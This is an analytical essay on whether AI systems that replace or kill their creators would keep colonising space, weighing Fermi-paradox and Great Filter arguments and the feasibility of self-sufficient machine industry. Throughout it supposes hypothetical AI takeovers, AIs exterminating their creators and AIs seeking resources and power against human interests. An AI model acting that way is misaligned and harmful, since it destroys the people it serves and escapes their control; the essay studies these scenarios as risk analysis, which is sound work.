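# Whether an expanding AI would keep colonising space after its creators die out

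## The silent sky and the question it raises about machines

The Fermi paradox is the tension between how many places technological life could have arisen and the lack of any sign of it. The Milky Way has about a hundred billion stars and is about ten billion years old, roughly twice the age of the Sun, so other species have had plenty of room and time to build rockets and radios before humans did. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" (the exact wording is uncertain) over lunch in the summer of 1950.

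The Fermi paradox usually concerns living aliens, but it also has a version about machines. Suppose a species builds machines that can work in space, and then dies out. The machines might keep spreading from star to star, take up some other aim, or stop. If they usually kept spreading, even short-lived species should have left something that reached us, and the empty sky would be evidence that species that build such machines are rare. If they usually stop, the silence is compatible with many dead civilisations.

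### Hart's argument from absence

Hart (1975) gave the argument its modern form in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*. He started from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. He reasoned that if other civilisations existed, some would have developed space travel and settled the Galaxy as humans settled the Earth, and they would be here. Anyone who thinks they exist therefore has to explain why they are not here. Hart considered four kinds of explanation: interstellar travel is impracticable, nobody wanted to come, nobody has had time, or visitors came and left.

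Hart did a short fuel calculation to check whether interstellar travel was practicable. A ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light has kinetic energy equal to about 0.5% of the energy contained in its mass. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of the energy in the fuel's mass, and Hart assumed that a third of that goes into the ship's motion. Getting up to speed then takes 2.14 times the ship's mass in fuel, so the ship starts out 3.14 times as heavy as it finishes. Slowing down at the far end multiplies that ratio by 3.14 again, so the whole trip takes about nine tons of fuel for each ton of ship, which Hart thought modest.

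Hart's reply to explanations based on aliens' motives has held up better than his claims about rocketry. Aliens might prefer contemplation, or blow themselves up soon after discovering nuclear energy, and either could be true of one civilisation. But to account for Fact A, the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth, an explanation must hold for every civilisation at every stage of its history, so a cause that works 90% of the time isn't enough. Hart granted that one or two species may have died in nuclear wars, but found it implausible that all of 10,000 had.

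The remaining explanation is that aliens have not had time to reach us. The disc of the Galaxy is some 100,000 light years across, so a frontier moving at a tenth of light speed needs about a million years to cross it, a ten-thousandth of the Galaxy's age. Hart's own figure, still repeated, is 650,000 years, which is smaller because his frontier starts from the Sun and travels only 65,000 light years. Since the Sun lies roughly 26,000 light years from the centre, a frontier that travels this far reaches most of the disc but not the far rim, and Hart claimed only "most of our Galaxy". The figure also allows no stops. If each colony waits about as long as a voyage lasts before sending out its own ships, the time roughly doubles, and Hart worked with a round two million years. For aliens to be merely late, the first starfaring species must have taken about 5,000 of these two-million-year periods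 to appear, and the second (us) less than one more.

The arithmetic behind the 650,000 years is sound, but the figure is for ships with people on board. Hart's travellers sleep through the voyage, live for thousands of years, or raise their children on the way, and he mentions robots only in passing, as crew for a cargo of frozen embryos. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) gives the same number for probes, a common mistake, whereas Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II* distinguishes Hart's starships from the self-reproducing robots that entered the argument later. The mistake hardly affects the crossing time, but it matters a good deal for what happens after an extinction, because machines might keep spreading after their creators die out, while living colonists could not.

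### Tipler's self-replicating probes

A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. The mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine which reproduces itself is possible in theory. Its core is a "universal constructor", which Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes* defines, in a quotation, as a machine "capable of making any device, given the construction materials and a construction program". A constructor given the program for itself can therefore build a copy of itself.

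Several people applied the idea to space travel. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits Michael Arbib with imagining a growing sphere of machines that reproduce each time they have travelled a set distance from home, and with asking what happens if they mutate. Robert Freitas made the first engineering study in 1980, in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*. His probe would deliver a "seed" factory of about 443 tons, which would build up local industry for 500 years and then produce more probes.

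Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, used the probes to argue that nobody else is out there. His paper appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society* in 1980, though many writers date it to 1981. A shorter piece appeared in *Physics Today* that year, which Tipler (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, called only a précis of the journal articles.

Tipler (1981), in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of the 1980 paper, describes a mission whose payload is a self-reproducing machine with roughly human intelligence, a device to slow it down on arrival and another to move it around the new system. The machine looks for asteroids, comets or other debris, builds copies of itself and its rocket, and launches them at the nearest stars, where they do the same. It then explores the system and reports back to the system where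 the mission began. The launching species pays only for the first few probes, which Tipler estimates at about three billion dollars, or a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme.

The speed of the wave depends on how long a probe takes to fly between stars and copy itself. Tipler assumed stars five light years apart, a cruising speed of a twentieth of light speed and 100 years for copying. Each five-light-year step then takes 200 years, so the wave advances 0.025 light years a year and crosses the Galaxy in four million years. For the chemical rockets of his day, boosted by a swing past Jupiter and the Sun, he estimated 300 million years.

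| Travellers | Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Time at each stop | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colony ships from the Sun (Hart) | 0.1 | none | 650,000 years for most of the Galaxy |
| The same, with pauses (Hart) | 0.1 | about one voyage | roughly 1.3 million years |
| Any frontier, edge to edge | 0.1 | none | 1 million years |
| Fast probes (Tipler) | 0.05 | 100 years | 4 million years |
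| Slow probes (Tipler) | 0.0003 | short beside the flight | 300 million years |

Even the slowest of these is about 3% of the Galaxy's age. A later estimate, from *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (Tipler 2007), is more doubtful. In it, a present-day rocket reaches the nearest star in 40,000 years, and the probes reach every star within 100 million years. But a rocket that slow travels at about a ten-thousandth of light speed, so crossing 100,000 light years would take closer to a billion years, unless later generations of probes fly faster. A billion years would still fit into the time available, though with less to spare.

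In his 1980 paper, Tipler argued that a programme like this would not need its launchers once it was under way. He was discussing the Drake equation, the standard formula for estimating how many civilisations are communicating at any one time, which includes a term for how long a civilisation lasts. He argued that if a civilisation with radio survives for a century or so, long enough to build a probe, its lifetime stops mattering, because the probes would explore the Galaxy automatically even after the civilisation died out.

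Tipler said in one sentence that the probes would carry on after their makers died out, and he gave no separate argument for it. The design supports the claim, because a probe that can repair itself during a flight of 10,000 years or more, and get its materials from asteroids when it arrives, already works without help. Two parts of the mission do depend on the makers. Someone has to read the reports, and if the plan is to raise living colonists, someone may have to send the data for synthesising a fertilised egg, which Tipler suggested could follow later by microwave. The probe can copy itself and move on without any of this help. Tipler also allowed that a faulty copy might lose the part of its program that keeps it under control. One of his answers was that the species that built the probes might not mind, because it could regard the machines as its heirs.

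In March 1982, *Physics Today* printed a run of letters responding to Tipler. The first, Preuss and Bolin's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, welcomed his challenge to the optimists, but most of the others were less friendly. Frank Drake, who devised the Drake equation, complained that Tipler treated whatever is possible as inevitable. He estimated that a probe with mining gear and braking fuel would weigh hundreds of tons, and that sending it at a tenth of light speed would use about as much energy as the United States produced in a century. This is an objection to launching a probe, but one launch is enough. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) describes the Hart-Tipler view, in which a single civilisation that decides to send probes could have reached every star by now.

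Two other letters deal more directly with machines that outlive their makers. Jonathan Katz wrote that anything like a modern computer would surely break down on such a journey, and that nobody knew how to build a self-reproducing machine. Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted that the machines would eventually consume one another as raw material, because the code that prevents this would decay. If either letter is right, the dead civilisation's probes stop, and Tipler's sentence is wrong.

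### The Great Filter

Hart and Tipler concluded that we are alone in the Galaxy. The economist Robin Hanson asked what that implies for our own future. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) sets out nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that visibly fills space: a suitable star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled bodies, tool-using animals with big brains, the stage humans have reached, and finally a "colonisation explosion". As far as anyone can see, nothing around any of the billion trillion stars in view has completed all nine. At least one step must therefore be far harder than it looks. The Great Filter is whatever step or steps stop almost all matter from becoming lasting life that spreads visibly through space.

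If the hard step is an early one, such as the origin of the cell, the filter is behind us. The sky is empty because almost nothing gets as far as we have, and our prospects may be good. If the early steps are easy, many species have reached our stage and nearly all of them have failed afterwards, so the filter is ahead of us. Hanson therefore thought that finding alien life would probably be bad news, because each sign that the early steps are easy makes it more likely that the hard step is still to come. Two years before the essay, in a mailing-list reply to someone who had suggested that the filter might have to do with AI, Hanson (1996) estimated that in the worst case, with the filter ahead, humanity's chance of starting an expanding wave would be about one in 10 to the power of 20.

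Machines can take Hanson's last step in place of the species that built them. His list of likely colonists included small, fast, self-reproducing machine intelligences, which he thought possible within a few centuries. A species can therefore go extinct and still, in his sense, get through the filter, provided its machines expand. This is the basis for the claim that an AI that kills its makers cannot explain the silent sky. Later modelling also tracks whatever spreads. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* extends the reasoning beyond our Galaxy with a three-parameter model of "artificial infections", which include but aren't limited to von Neumann probes.

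### When the creators die, and what happens next

Call the species that built the machines the creators. Whether its death ends the expansion depends first of all on when it comes.

The creators may die out before the machines can power, repair and reproduce themselves without help. The machines would then run only until they ran out of spare parts or fuel. If the creators die after the machines become self-sufficient but before any have left for another star, the machines can still expand, and whether they do depends on their goals. If the creators die after the first launch, which is the case Tipler had in mind, events at home can no longer affect the part of the system that has left. But if that part is a single probe, one breakdown could destroy it, and Hanson counted an expansion as lasting only when it had grown too large for any single disaster to end it.

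How the creators die out also matters, mostly because of what it implies about the machines left behind. An AI that kills its creators must be very capable and have aims that conflict with theirs, though it could still kill them before it is able to keep itself running. We can infer little about the machines' aims from a war or an asteroid impact, either of which may also wreck the factories. If the creators dwindle, for instance through falling birth rates, the machines may have centuries to take over the work with everything intact.

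After their creators die out, the machines may continue what they were doing, change their aims, or stall. Stalling means that they stop spreading for good, because they break down, lack a reason to go on, or choose to stop. Machines that change their aims may or may not spread. For example, machines built to survey stars might end up expanding for some purpose of their own. They would still be expansionist AI, meaning artificial agents that spread to new star systems and use their resources, for whatever reason.

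Whether colonisation continues can depend on when the creators die out. In one simple case, ten of Tipler's slow probes leave for ten nearby stars, and 500 years later a pandemic kills everyone at home. The probes have covered 0.15 light years and are coasting with their engines off, so the pandemic doesn't affect their flight. If they work as designed, the first arrives some 13,500 years later and starts using the asteroids to build copies. If the pandemic instead comes the year before launch, the probes are still on the ground. They corrode there if the machines at home can't keep the power on by themselves. If the machines can, a launch still needs one of them to have a reason to order it. Even probes already in flight would arrive and wait, without copying themselves, if their builders had required a signal from home before each round of copying.

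## The argument that AI cannot explain the silence

If machines can go on expanding after their creators die, an AI takeover is a poor explanation for an empty sky. A nuclear war or an engineered plague could end a species and leave nothing visible from another star. An AI that kills its creators survives them, and may go on to build and launch things. Hanson made this point in a bracketed aside in a blog post, which Gregory Lewis quoted in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012). A UFAI, or unfriendly AI, is one whose aims are bad for human beings. Hanson wanted his readers to expect a substantial chance of some disaster between our present stage and visible expansion, but said it "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

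The aside depends on five steps:

1. Machines that replace their creators can keep themselves running.
2. They spread to other stars.
3. They keep spreading for long enough to cover a large region.
4. If this had happened within range of us, we would see the machines, or they would already be here.
5. We see nothing, and nothing is here.

If all five are right, machines of this kind haven't replaced any civilisation within range. Either hardly any civilisations build them, or something else stops civilisations first. This leaves open how dangerous AI is to a species that does build it.

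Hanson's 1998 essay gives some support to the idea that the machines would keep spreading. Hanson argued that colonists who move on come to outnumber those who stay put. This reasoning works when there are many colonists with different habits, but less well for a single AI that controls everything launched from its home system.

The argument also depends on what Hanson means by getting through the filter, which machines can do as well as living colonists. Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, required only that a civilisation be "big and visible on astronomical scales". If getting through required living descendants, AI could be the filter even if it filled the Galaxy, but the filter would then no longer explain why the Galaxy looks empty.

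### Grace, Lewis and Armstrong

Katja Grace set out an early version of this argument in *SIA says AI is no big threat* (2010). She considered an AI that explodes in power, leaves human control and rearranges the reachable universe to suit its goals. If humans are going to cause such an explosion, the whole of the filter is already behind us, whether or not any humans survive. We would also be the first to cause one within roughly our past light cone, the region from which light has had time to reach us, because otherwise our part of the universe would already look different.

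Grace then reasoned in the other direction, from the silence to the likelihood of an AI explosion. So many stars have produced nothing that the filter must be enormous. Learning this should raise our estimates of both how much of it we have passed and how much is still to come. But an AI explosion requires that almost none of it is still to come, so the silence is evidence against one. This evidence is much stronger if we accept a principle about reasoning from one's own existence, which Grace had used in *SIA doomsday* (2010) to argue that the filter is probably ahead. She concluded that we are less likely than we thought either to colonise space peacefully or to "horribly colonize it" through an unfriendly AI.

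Lewis, who posted on the forum LessWrong as Thrasymachus, turned this into a trade-off. If you are confident that the filter is ahead, then many civilisations have reached our stage and none has left an expanding AI, so expanding AI can't be the main danger. If you are confident that AI is the main danger, you should think that most of the filter is behind us. Otherwise many civilisations would have reached our stage, and their AIs would be visible or would have wiped us out. Lewis reposted the piece on his own site about two years later as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015).

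He took the silence to be substantial evidence for lowering AI's share of the total risk to humanity. But he also described a case in which that doesn't follow. In this case, a planet has one chance in a googol (10 to the power of 100) of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life has one chance in ten of getting safely through the arrival of superhuman AI. The sky would then be empty whatever AIs tend to do, because nobody else would exist to build one, but our own chance of getting through safely would still be one in ten.

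Some of the people who replied to Lewis thought the point was old. One of them, from the circle around the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on AI risk, wrote that its members had always believed that unfriendly AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the puzzle. AI makes the puzzle worse because some species that destroy themselves would leave behind an AI that expands into space, instead of a quiet planet. Another commenter argued that if the filter is ahead and AI isn't it, we are probably facing an unidentified danger much likelier than runaway AI. One commenter hoped instead for "a hidden rarity factor", meaning that species like ours are much rarer than they seem.

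Some commenters also doubted that anyone held the view Lewis was attacking. One called it absurd on its face, since it only replaces a universal failure of living civilisations to colonise with a universal failure of robotic ones. Others in the thread found it mainly in long lists of possible solutions to the Fermi paradox, including Wikipedia's.

In his LessWrong post *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, Stuart Armstrong (2014) argues that an AI, once developed, could "easily" colonise the universe. The Great Filter, whatever prevents star-spanning civilisations, must therefore act before anyone develops AI. If AI is easy to build, we might already have built it or be about to, so the filter must be behind us. Something could still stop us only if AI is hard, because that leaves a gap between our stage and AI. By the same reasoning, the closer a civilisation gets to such an AI without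 being stopped, the more of the filter it must already have passed.

One reader suggested that AI might be fairly easy, perhaps fifty years away, and that species tend to die out when they are on the verge of it. The reply was that different species would make their discoveries in different orders, so a dangerous technology could destroy nearly all of them at this stage only if it almost always came just before superhuman AI. I find this reply fairly convincing if the cause is a single invention, but less so if it is a general breakdown brought on by rapid technical change.

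The larger gap in the argument is that an AI able to colonise the universe might not do so. Armstrong wrote that an AI could colonise it, and another reader agreed but asked how likely the AI was to decide to. If it stayed at home, the sky would look as empty as if the AI had never existed.

### Bailey's case for AI as the filter

Mark Bailey, who heads a data science department at the National Intelligence University in the United States, defends the view that Lewis's commenters had trouble finding. In *Could AI be the Great Filter*, Bailey (2023) argues by elimination. He cites an estimate that natural causes have less than one chance in 14,000 of ending humanity in any given year, and probably less than one in 87,000. Climate change is slow enough for an intelligent species to respond to. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, and humans have survived them so far. AI is harder to control, people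 understand it poorly, and it may acquire goals that its designers never intended. Bailey compares its arrival to that of a second intelligent species, citing the extinction of the Neanderthals.

He then considers the objection that an AI might have no desire to expand, since the urge to conquer is a leftover of biological evolution. He answers that an AI would want resources and power because they help with almost any goal. But this is also the main reason to think that AIs would spread, which is a step in the argument against him. The more confident we are that AIs seek resources everywhere, the more surprising it is that we see no AIs.

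Bailey considers an AI that spreads through space but does not treat its expansion as a difficulty. He suggests that a competitive alien AI might come looking for resources, including Earth's, and that the filter may be some species' AI offspring, "now moving through the cosmos extinguishing any biological competitors who make themselves known". Such an AI could explain why living civilisations are silent, but its own silence would still need explaining. It would have to travel widely while using so little that nobody notices, which fits badly with Bailey's suggestion that it would seek resources.

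Part of the disagreement is about definitions, which affect what would count as evidence. Bailey defines the filter as an event that usually prevents the emergence of intelligent life, so an AI that exterminates living species can qualify even if the AI itself thrives. Bailey thinks that finding an artificial alien intelligence, with no sign of an earlier biological one, would support the idea that AI is a cause of the filter. Such a discovery would certainly suggest that AIs replace their creators. But if the AI had spread widely enough to be visible on astronomical scales, it would be the first known case of anything passing the filter as Hanson defines it.

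Bailey also rejects an early filter, arguing that we should assume Earth is typical of planets like it. That assumption implies many civilisations at our stage or beyond, and the more there are, the less likely it is that AI silenced them all.

### Why one exception is enough

An AI might kill its creators and stay at home. One commenter who replied to Lewis described an AI whose goals don't involve acquiring resources beyond its own solar system, and which would therefore leave nothing for us to see. The same commenter doubted that this possibility could make AI the filter, because among many takeovers, at least one would probably have produced an AI that consumes everything in reach. Hart rejected explanations based on aliens' motives for much the same reason.

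Suppose n civilisations in the region we could observe reach the AI stage, and each has a chance s of leaving nothing that expands visibly. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them are silent is s to the power n.

| Chance that one civilisation is silent (s) | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 27% | 2 in a million | effectively zero | effectively zero |
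| 0.9 | 90% | 35% | 3 in 100,000 | effectively zero |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 4 in 100,000 |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If s is 0.9, a single civilisation will probably be silent, but the chance that a thousand all are is about 2 in 10 to the power of 46. When n is large, universal silence is more likely than not only if the expected number of civilisations that expand, n times (1 − s), is below about 0.7. With a thousand civilisations, each could have at most about a seven in ten thousand chance of expanding.

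The same arithmetic applies to the filter as a whole. *Beware future filters* (Hanson 2010) starts from the observation that none of the more than 10²⁰ visible stars has produced a visible interstellar civilisation. If even a tenth of a filter that size, measured in powers of ten, lies ahead of us, our chance of starting an expanding wave is below 1%. In terms of n and s, the early steps would let about a hundred civilisations reach our stage, and s would be about 0.99. If half the filter lay ahead, ten billion civilisations would reach our stage, and all but about one would have to fail. AI could be responsible for that only if almost all takeovers ended in silence.

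The argument came up again on X in June 2026, in an exchange between the economist Ben Golub, the AI researcher Gavin Leech, Hanson, and Anders Sandberg, who has worked on the Fermi paradox. Leech gave probabilities, which he admitted were made up, for three ways an AI takeover could end in silence. They added up to 27%. Someone replied by raising 0.27 to the power n, where n is the number of civilisations. For ten civilisations, that gives about two chances in a million.

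However, a tiny result like this counts against believing both that many civilisations reach the AI stage and that a fair share of them end up expanding. It doesn't show which belief is wrong. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a LessWrong post, accepts the first and rejects the second. It argues that, unless we are unique, something must limit every civilisation before it grows by another five to seven orders of magnitude. The limit may well be self-destruction, but it can't be an AI that consumes resources without end.

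In a comment on *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a reader asked why the silence shouldn't suggest instead that we are the only civilisation in our past light cone. They also asked whether an AI that had destroyed its creators would be any more likely to expand than a civilisation that had avoided destruction. If both would expand, the silence is equally strong evidence against each, so it gives no special reason to feel safe from AI.

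We have good reason to take small n seriously. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites 2018 work by Sandberg and colleagues suggesting that uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude. On that view we may well be alone, and the empty sky can't change our opinion of later dangers much. If n is zero, the sky is silent whatever the value of s, so we would see the same thing whether AI was harmless or almost certain to kill us.

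### When the failures have a common cause

Raising s to the power n assumes that each civilisation's outcome is independent of the others. Someone who puts the chance of silence at 27% may not be assuming this. They might mean that 27% of takeovers end in silence, in which case ten takeovers would be very unlikely to all end that way. But they might mean that there is a 27% chance that some obstacle stops all such machines everywhere. The chance of universal silence is then at least 27%, however many civilisations there are.

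More generally, uncertainty about a value of s that all civilisations share makes silence more likely than the simple formula implies. If s is equally likely to be 0.8 or exactly 1, its average is 0.9, for which the formula gives a thousand civilisations practically no chance of silence. But there is a 50% chance that s is 1, which would make silence certain, so the true chance of silence is at least 50%. If every value of s between 0 and 1 were equally likely, the chance of silence would be 1 in (n + 1). For a thousand civilisations that is about one in a thousand, which is low but far higher than the 0.5 to the power 1,000 that the formula gives for the average value of s.

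Known differences between civilisations have the opposite effect and make silence less likely. Suppose that nine of ten civilisations are certain to stall and one is certain to expand. The average s is again 0.9, but silence is now impossible, whereas ten identical civilisations with that average would all be silent 35% of the time. In a less extreme case, with s at 0.8 for five civilisations and 1 for the other five, the chance of silence is 33%. The idea that AI explains the silence is therefore more plausible if civilisations face a common obstacle than if their chances of stalling differ.

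Armstrong's readers proposed several common obstacles. Our physics is incomplete, and some unknown fact might make interstellar colonisation impossible. Colonisation might also be possible but unattractive. The reader who suggested this pointed out that modern states are far richer and better at building than ancient Egypt, yet no ruler of the last century was buried in anything like a pyramid. Since the number of civilisations is finite, the number that want to expand could be zero. The comparison shows that ability doesn't guarantee interest, but human rulers share much of their history and culture, and AIs from unrelated planets would not. An obstacle that stopped all but one in a thousand civilisations wouldn't explain the silence if there were many thousands of them.

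The weight we should give a common obstacle depends on our initial beliefs about n. Another reader of Armstrong's post accepted the argument but thought its conclusion too strong. This reader reasoned that if there is a Great Filter, something surprising happens somewhere, so we should consider even unlikely possibilities, such as a mistake in our astrophysics.

Suppose we give a 5% chance to an obstacle that stops every AI from expanding, and assume that without it about a tenth of civilisations expand. If we think there are equally likely to be no other civilisations or a thousand, an empty sky should raise the 5% to about 10%. If we were 99% sure there were a thousand, it should raise it to 84%. An empty sky is therefore strong evidence for such an obstacle only if we were already confident that there are many other civilisations.

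### Evidence for both dangers at once

In *When two existential risks are better than one*, James Miller (2018), an economist at Smith College, asks what we should think if we had good evidence for both an unfriendly AI and a filter ahead. He takes the two dangers to be anti-correlated, for the reasons Lewis gave, and builds models in which we face at most one of them but can receive evidence for both. He concludes that convincing evidence for both should possibly make us more optimistic about our long-term survival than convincing evidence for only one.

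An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose we start with equal chances that a late filter will destroy us, that AI will, and that neither will. A warning of the filter appears 90% of the time if the filter is the real danger, 30% of the time if we are safe, and 1% of the time if AI is the real danger. Warnings about AI have the same probabilities, with the two dangers swapped. One warning alone lowers our chance of being safe from 33% to 25%. Both together raise it to 83%, because each warning is strong evidence against the other danger, which makes two false alarms the most likely explanation.

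Miller was right to say only "possibly", because the result depends on false alarms being rarer when the other danger is real than when we are safe. If they are equally common, at 30%, the two warnings together lower our chance of being safe to 14%. Some real evidence would probably be closer to this second case. For example, Hanson pointed out that finding independently evolved life on a nearby planet would be a warning of a late filter. That discovery would be just as surprising if an expanding AI were about to replace us as it would be if humans were going to survive and fill the Galaxy themselves, since the filter would have to be behind us in both cases.

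His starting point, that we face at most one of the two dangers, also holds only if the AI expands where others could see it. If AIs usually kill their creators and then break down, AI and the late filter could be the same danger, and evidence for one would be evidence for the other.

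## Whether machines could keep running without their creators

If an AI killed its creators and then broke down, there would be as little activity to detect in space as after a nuclear war. So we need to know whether machines could keep running without their creators before asking whether they would try to spread.

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposes a test for whether machines are self-sufficient, meaning that they can power, repair and reproduce themselves without help. The test is whether AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra counts chips, power stations and robots as part of the system, along with the software.

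### What the machines would have to do

To keep a large data centre running after everyone dies, robots would have to run the power stations and the grid that supply its electricity. Turbines, cables and solar panels wear out, and replacing them takes metal and glass, so robots would also have to work the mines and refineries. The chips wear out too. Cotra's list of the steps for making more starts with mining high-purity quartz. The robots would then have to turn the quartz into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and put up new buildings and power sources for the finished chips.

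All the equipment in this chain also breaks. Robots need new motors, furnaces need new linings, and lithography machines need parts from many specialised factories. The machines are self-sufficient only if they can replace all of this equipment, including the equipment that makes the replacements.

A gap in the supply chain may take a long time to show. A coal-fired power station soon stops without coal deliveries, but a data centre that can't get new chips might run for years on its old ones. Cotra points out that even if AI systems had the skills for every job in the chain, there might be too few robots to take over if people were still doing the physical work when they died.

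### Closure and the last few per cent

Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of its own parts and materials that a factory can make. A team of NASA and university researchers studied closure in the summer of 1980, and NASA published their results in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). Robert Freitas, who had just designed his self-reproducing interstellar probe, co-edited the report.

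The team's lunar version started from a seed of 100 tons. Paving robots would melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs, and mining robots would dig up more soil. One section of the factory would extract the chemical elements, another would turn them into parts, and a third would assemble them into machines, all under a roof of solar cells. The team estimated that the seed could make its own mass in machinery every year.

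*Feasibility*, the part of the study on whether anyone could build such a factory, divides closure into matter, energy and information. A factory has matter closure if it can make all its own parts, energy closure if it can power the work, and information closure if it can control the work. A lunar factory that people run by remote control could have matter and energy closure without information closure, and it would stop when those people died.

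The team also gave a condition for a complete parts list to exist. To make a part, a factory may need tools containing parts that it doesn't yet make, which must then be added to the list. The list eventually ends if each part requires fewer than one new part on average, but grows forever if each requires more than one. For example, a factory that starts with 1,000 parts and needs one new part for every two on the list will add 500, then 250, then 125 and so on, and will finish with about 2,000.

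Human industry as a whole already passes this test, since people and their machines make every machine. Full closure is therefore possible for a planet-scale economy if robots can replace the people. The team didn't know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

Earlier studies of space manufacturing had found that 90 to 96% closure was attainable for particular products, though not for a factory that copies itself. The NASA team called the remainder "vitamin parts" and gave microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. Because these parts are light but hard to make, it would be sensible to ship them from Earth, but the shipments would end when the creators died out.

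Suppose a 100-ton factory can make 95% of its own mass, and its creators die leaving 500 tons of the parts it cannot make. Each new factory needs five tons of these parts, so the machines can build 100 more. If the number of factories doubles every year, the parts run out in less than seven years. If each factory can make 99% of its mass, the same supply is enough for 500 more factories, but it still runs out in about nine years. Slower growth would make the supply last longer, but repairs would eventually use it up, so the machines could continue indefinitely only if they could make every part themselves.

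The last few per cent also require the most lunar soil. The NASA team calculated how much soil a factory must process for each ton of new machinery. The tons needed for each element equal its share of the machinery divided by its share of the soil, adjusted for the 7% that the process fails to extract. The factory must process enough soil for whichever element requires the most. If iron makes up half of the machinery and 13.2% of the soil, about four tons of soil are enough. If copper makes up just 1% of the machinery and 14 parts per million of the soil, it takes about 750 tons.

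| Materials in the machine | Number of elements | Tons of soil per ton of machine, for full closure | Tons of soil for a 100-ton copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory | 18 | 45 | 4,500 |
| Average non-fuel materials people use | 28 | 1,631 | about 163,000 |
| The mix used by US industry | 84 | 2,984 | about 298,000 |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 tons of soil per ton of machine was enough for more than 90% closure. A machine that has to run without supplies should therefore be made from a few common elements. Modern electronics use many elements, some of them rare.

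### Why chips are the hardest part

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has spent years trying to design a factory that could make all its own parts from lunar or asteroid material. His *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016) argues that such a factory must make nearly everything it needs, and therefore can't use ordinary chips. A chip foundry costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 complex physical and chemical processes, which need large stocks of chemicals. Ellery calls a foundry "totally infeasible as part of a self-replicating system", and accepts that this also rules out present-day computers and high-efficiency solar cells. The NASA team had set aside about three tons of their seed for making electronics. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) also concludes that making transistors on the Moon is not feasible.

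Ellery's solution is to use vacuum tubes, the glass valves found in early computers. They need only a few materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) reports that his group has 3D-printed an electric motor, although it still needs some assembly by hand, and has used a printed motor to join structural panels. The group had not yet printed the vacuum tubes. "Imminent" seems optimistic when nobody has printed the machine's electronics, and Ellery describes the closure conditions as "strict and unforgiving".

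Vacuum tubes make the factory easier to copy, but they may not be able to run the AI. A modern AI chip contains billions of transistors, each far smaller than a tube. Ellery hopes to save space by building neural networks directly into the circuits. Such circuits might be able to control a mining robot, but nobody has shown that they could run an AI capable of replacing a civilisation. A simple factory might therefore keep copying itself after the AI that designed it had run out of working chips.

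However, Ellery's conclusion applies to fitting today's kind of foundry into a small seed. A seed could start with vacuum tubes and build up to a chip industry over centuries, if it carried the instructions. An advanced AI might also find a different technology. Cotra imagines AIs eventually running on microscopic machines that, like bacteria, copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Computing with such machines is speculative, but bacteria show that something tiny can make all its own parts.

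### How much still depends on people

AI systems have recently become much better at long computer tasks. According to METR estimates cited in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), the longest tasks that AI could complete about half the time in 2022 were ones that would take a skilled person about 30 seconds. By 2026, they were ones that would take around 12 hours. However, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), humans still choose the research goals, and AI cannot yet repeatedly build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance.

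Physical production is much further from running without people. Cotra points out in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that output in every major sector of the economy would still fall to zero if all the people were removed. Tractors have made farmers far more productive, but without farmers the tractors would produce nothing. Cotra uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines can first produce anything by themselves, however badly. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy, but producing AI's hardware also requires mining, electrical engineering, semiconductor manufacturing and enough robots to do the work.

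In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, disagree about when AI could sustain itself without people. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, but thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the next 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

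Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so better AI would quickly make them useful. Lee doubts that their hands are good enough, and he worries even more about repairs. A robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out can't sustain an economy. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, since that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. If a mine in Chile needs someone on site for the last 1%, it can't keep running without people.

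They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers' knowledge of which settings a particular machine needs would be lost. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her first argument is strongest for chip factories, where there is the most profit to be made, and weaker for the thousands of obscure companies that supply them.

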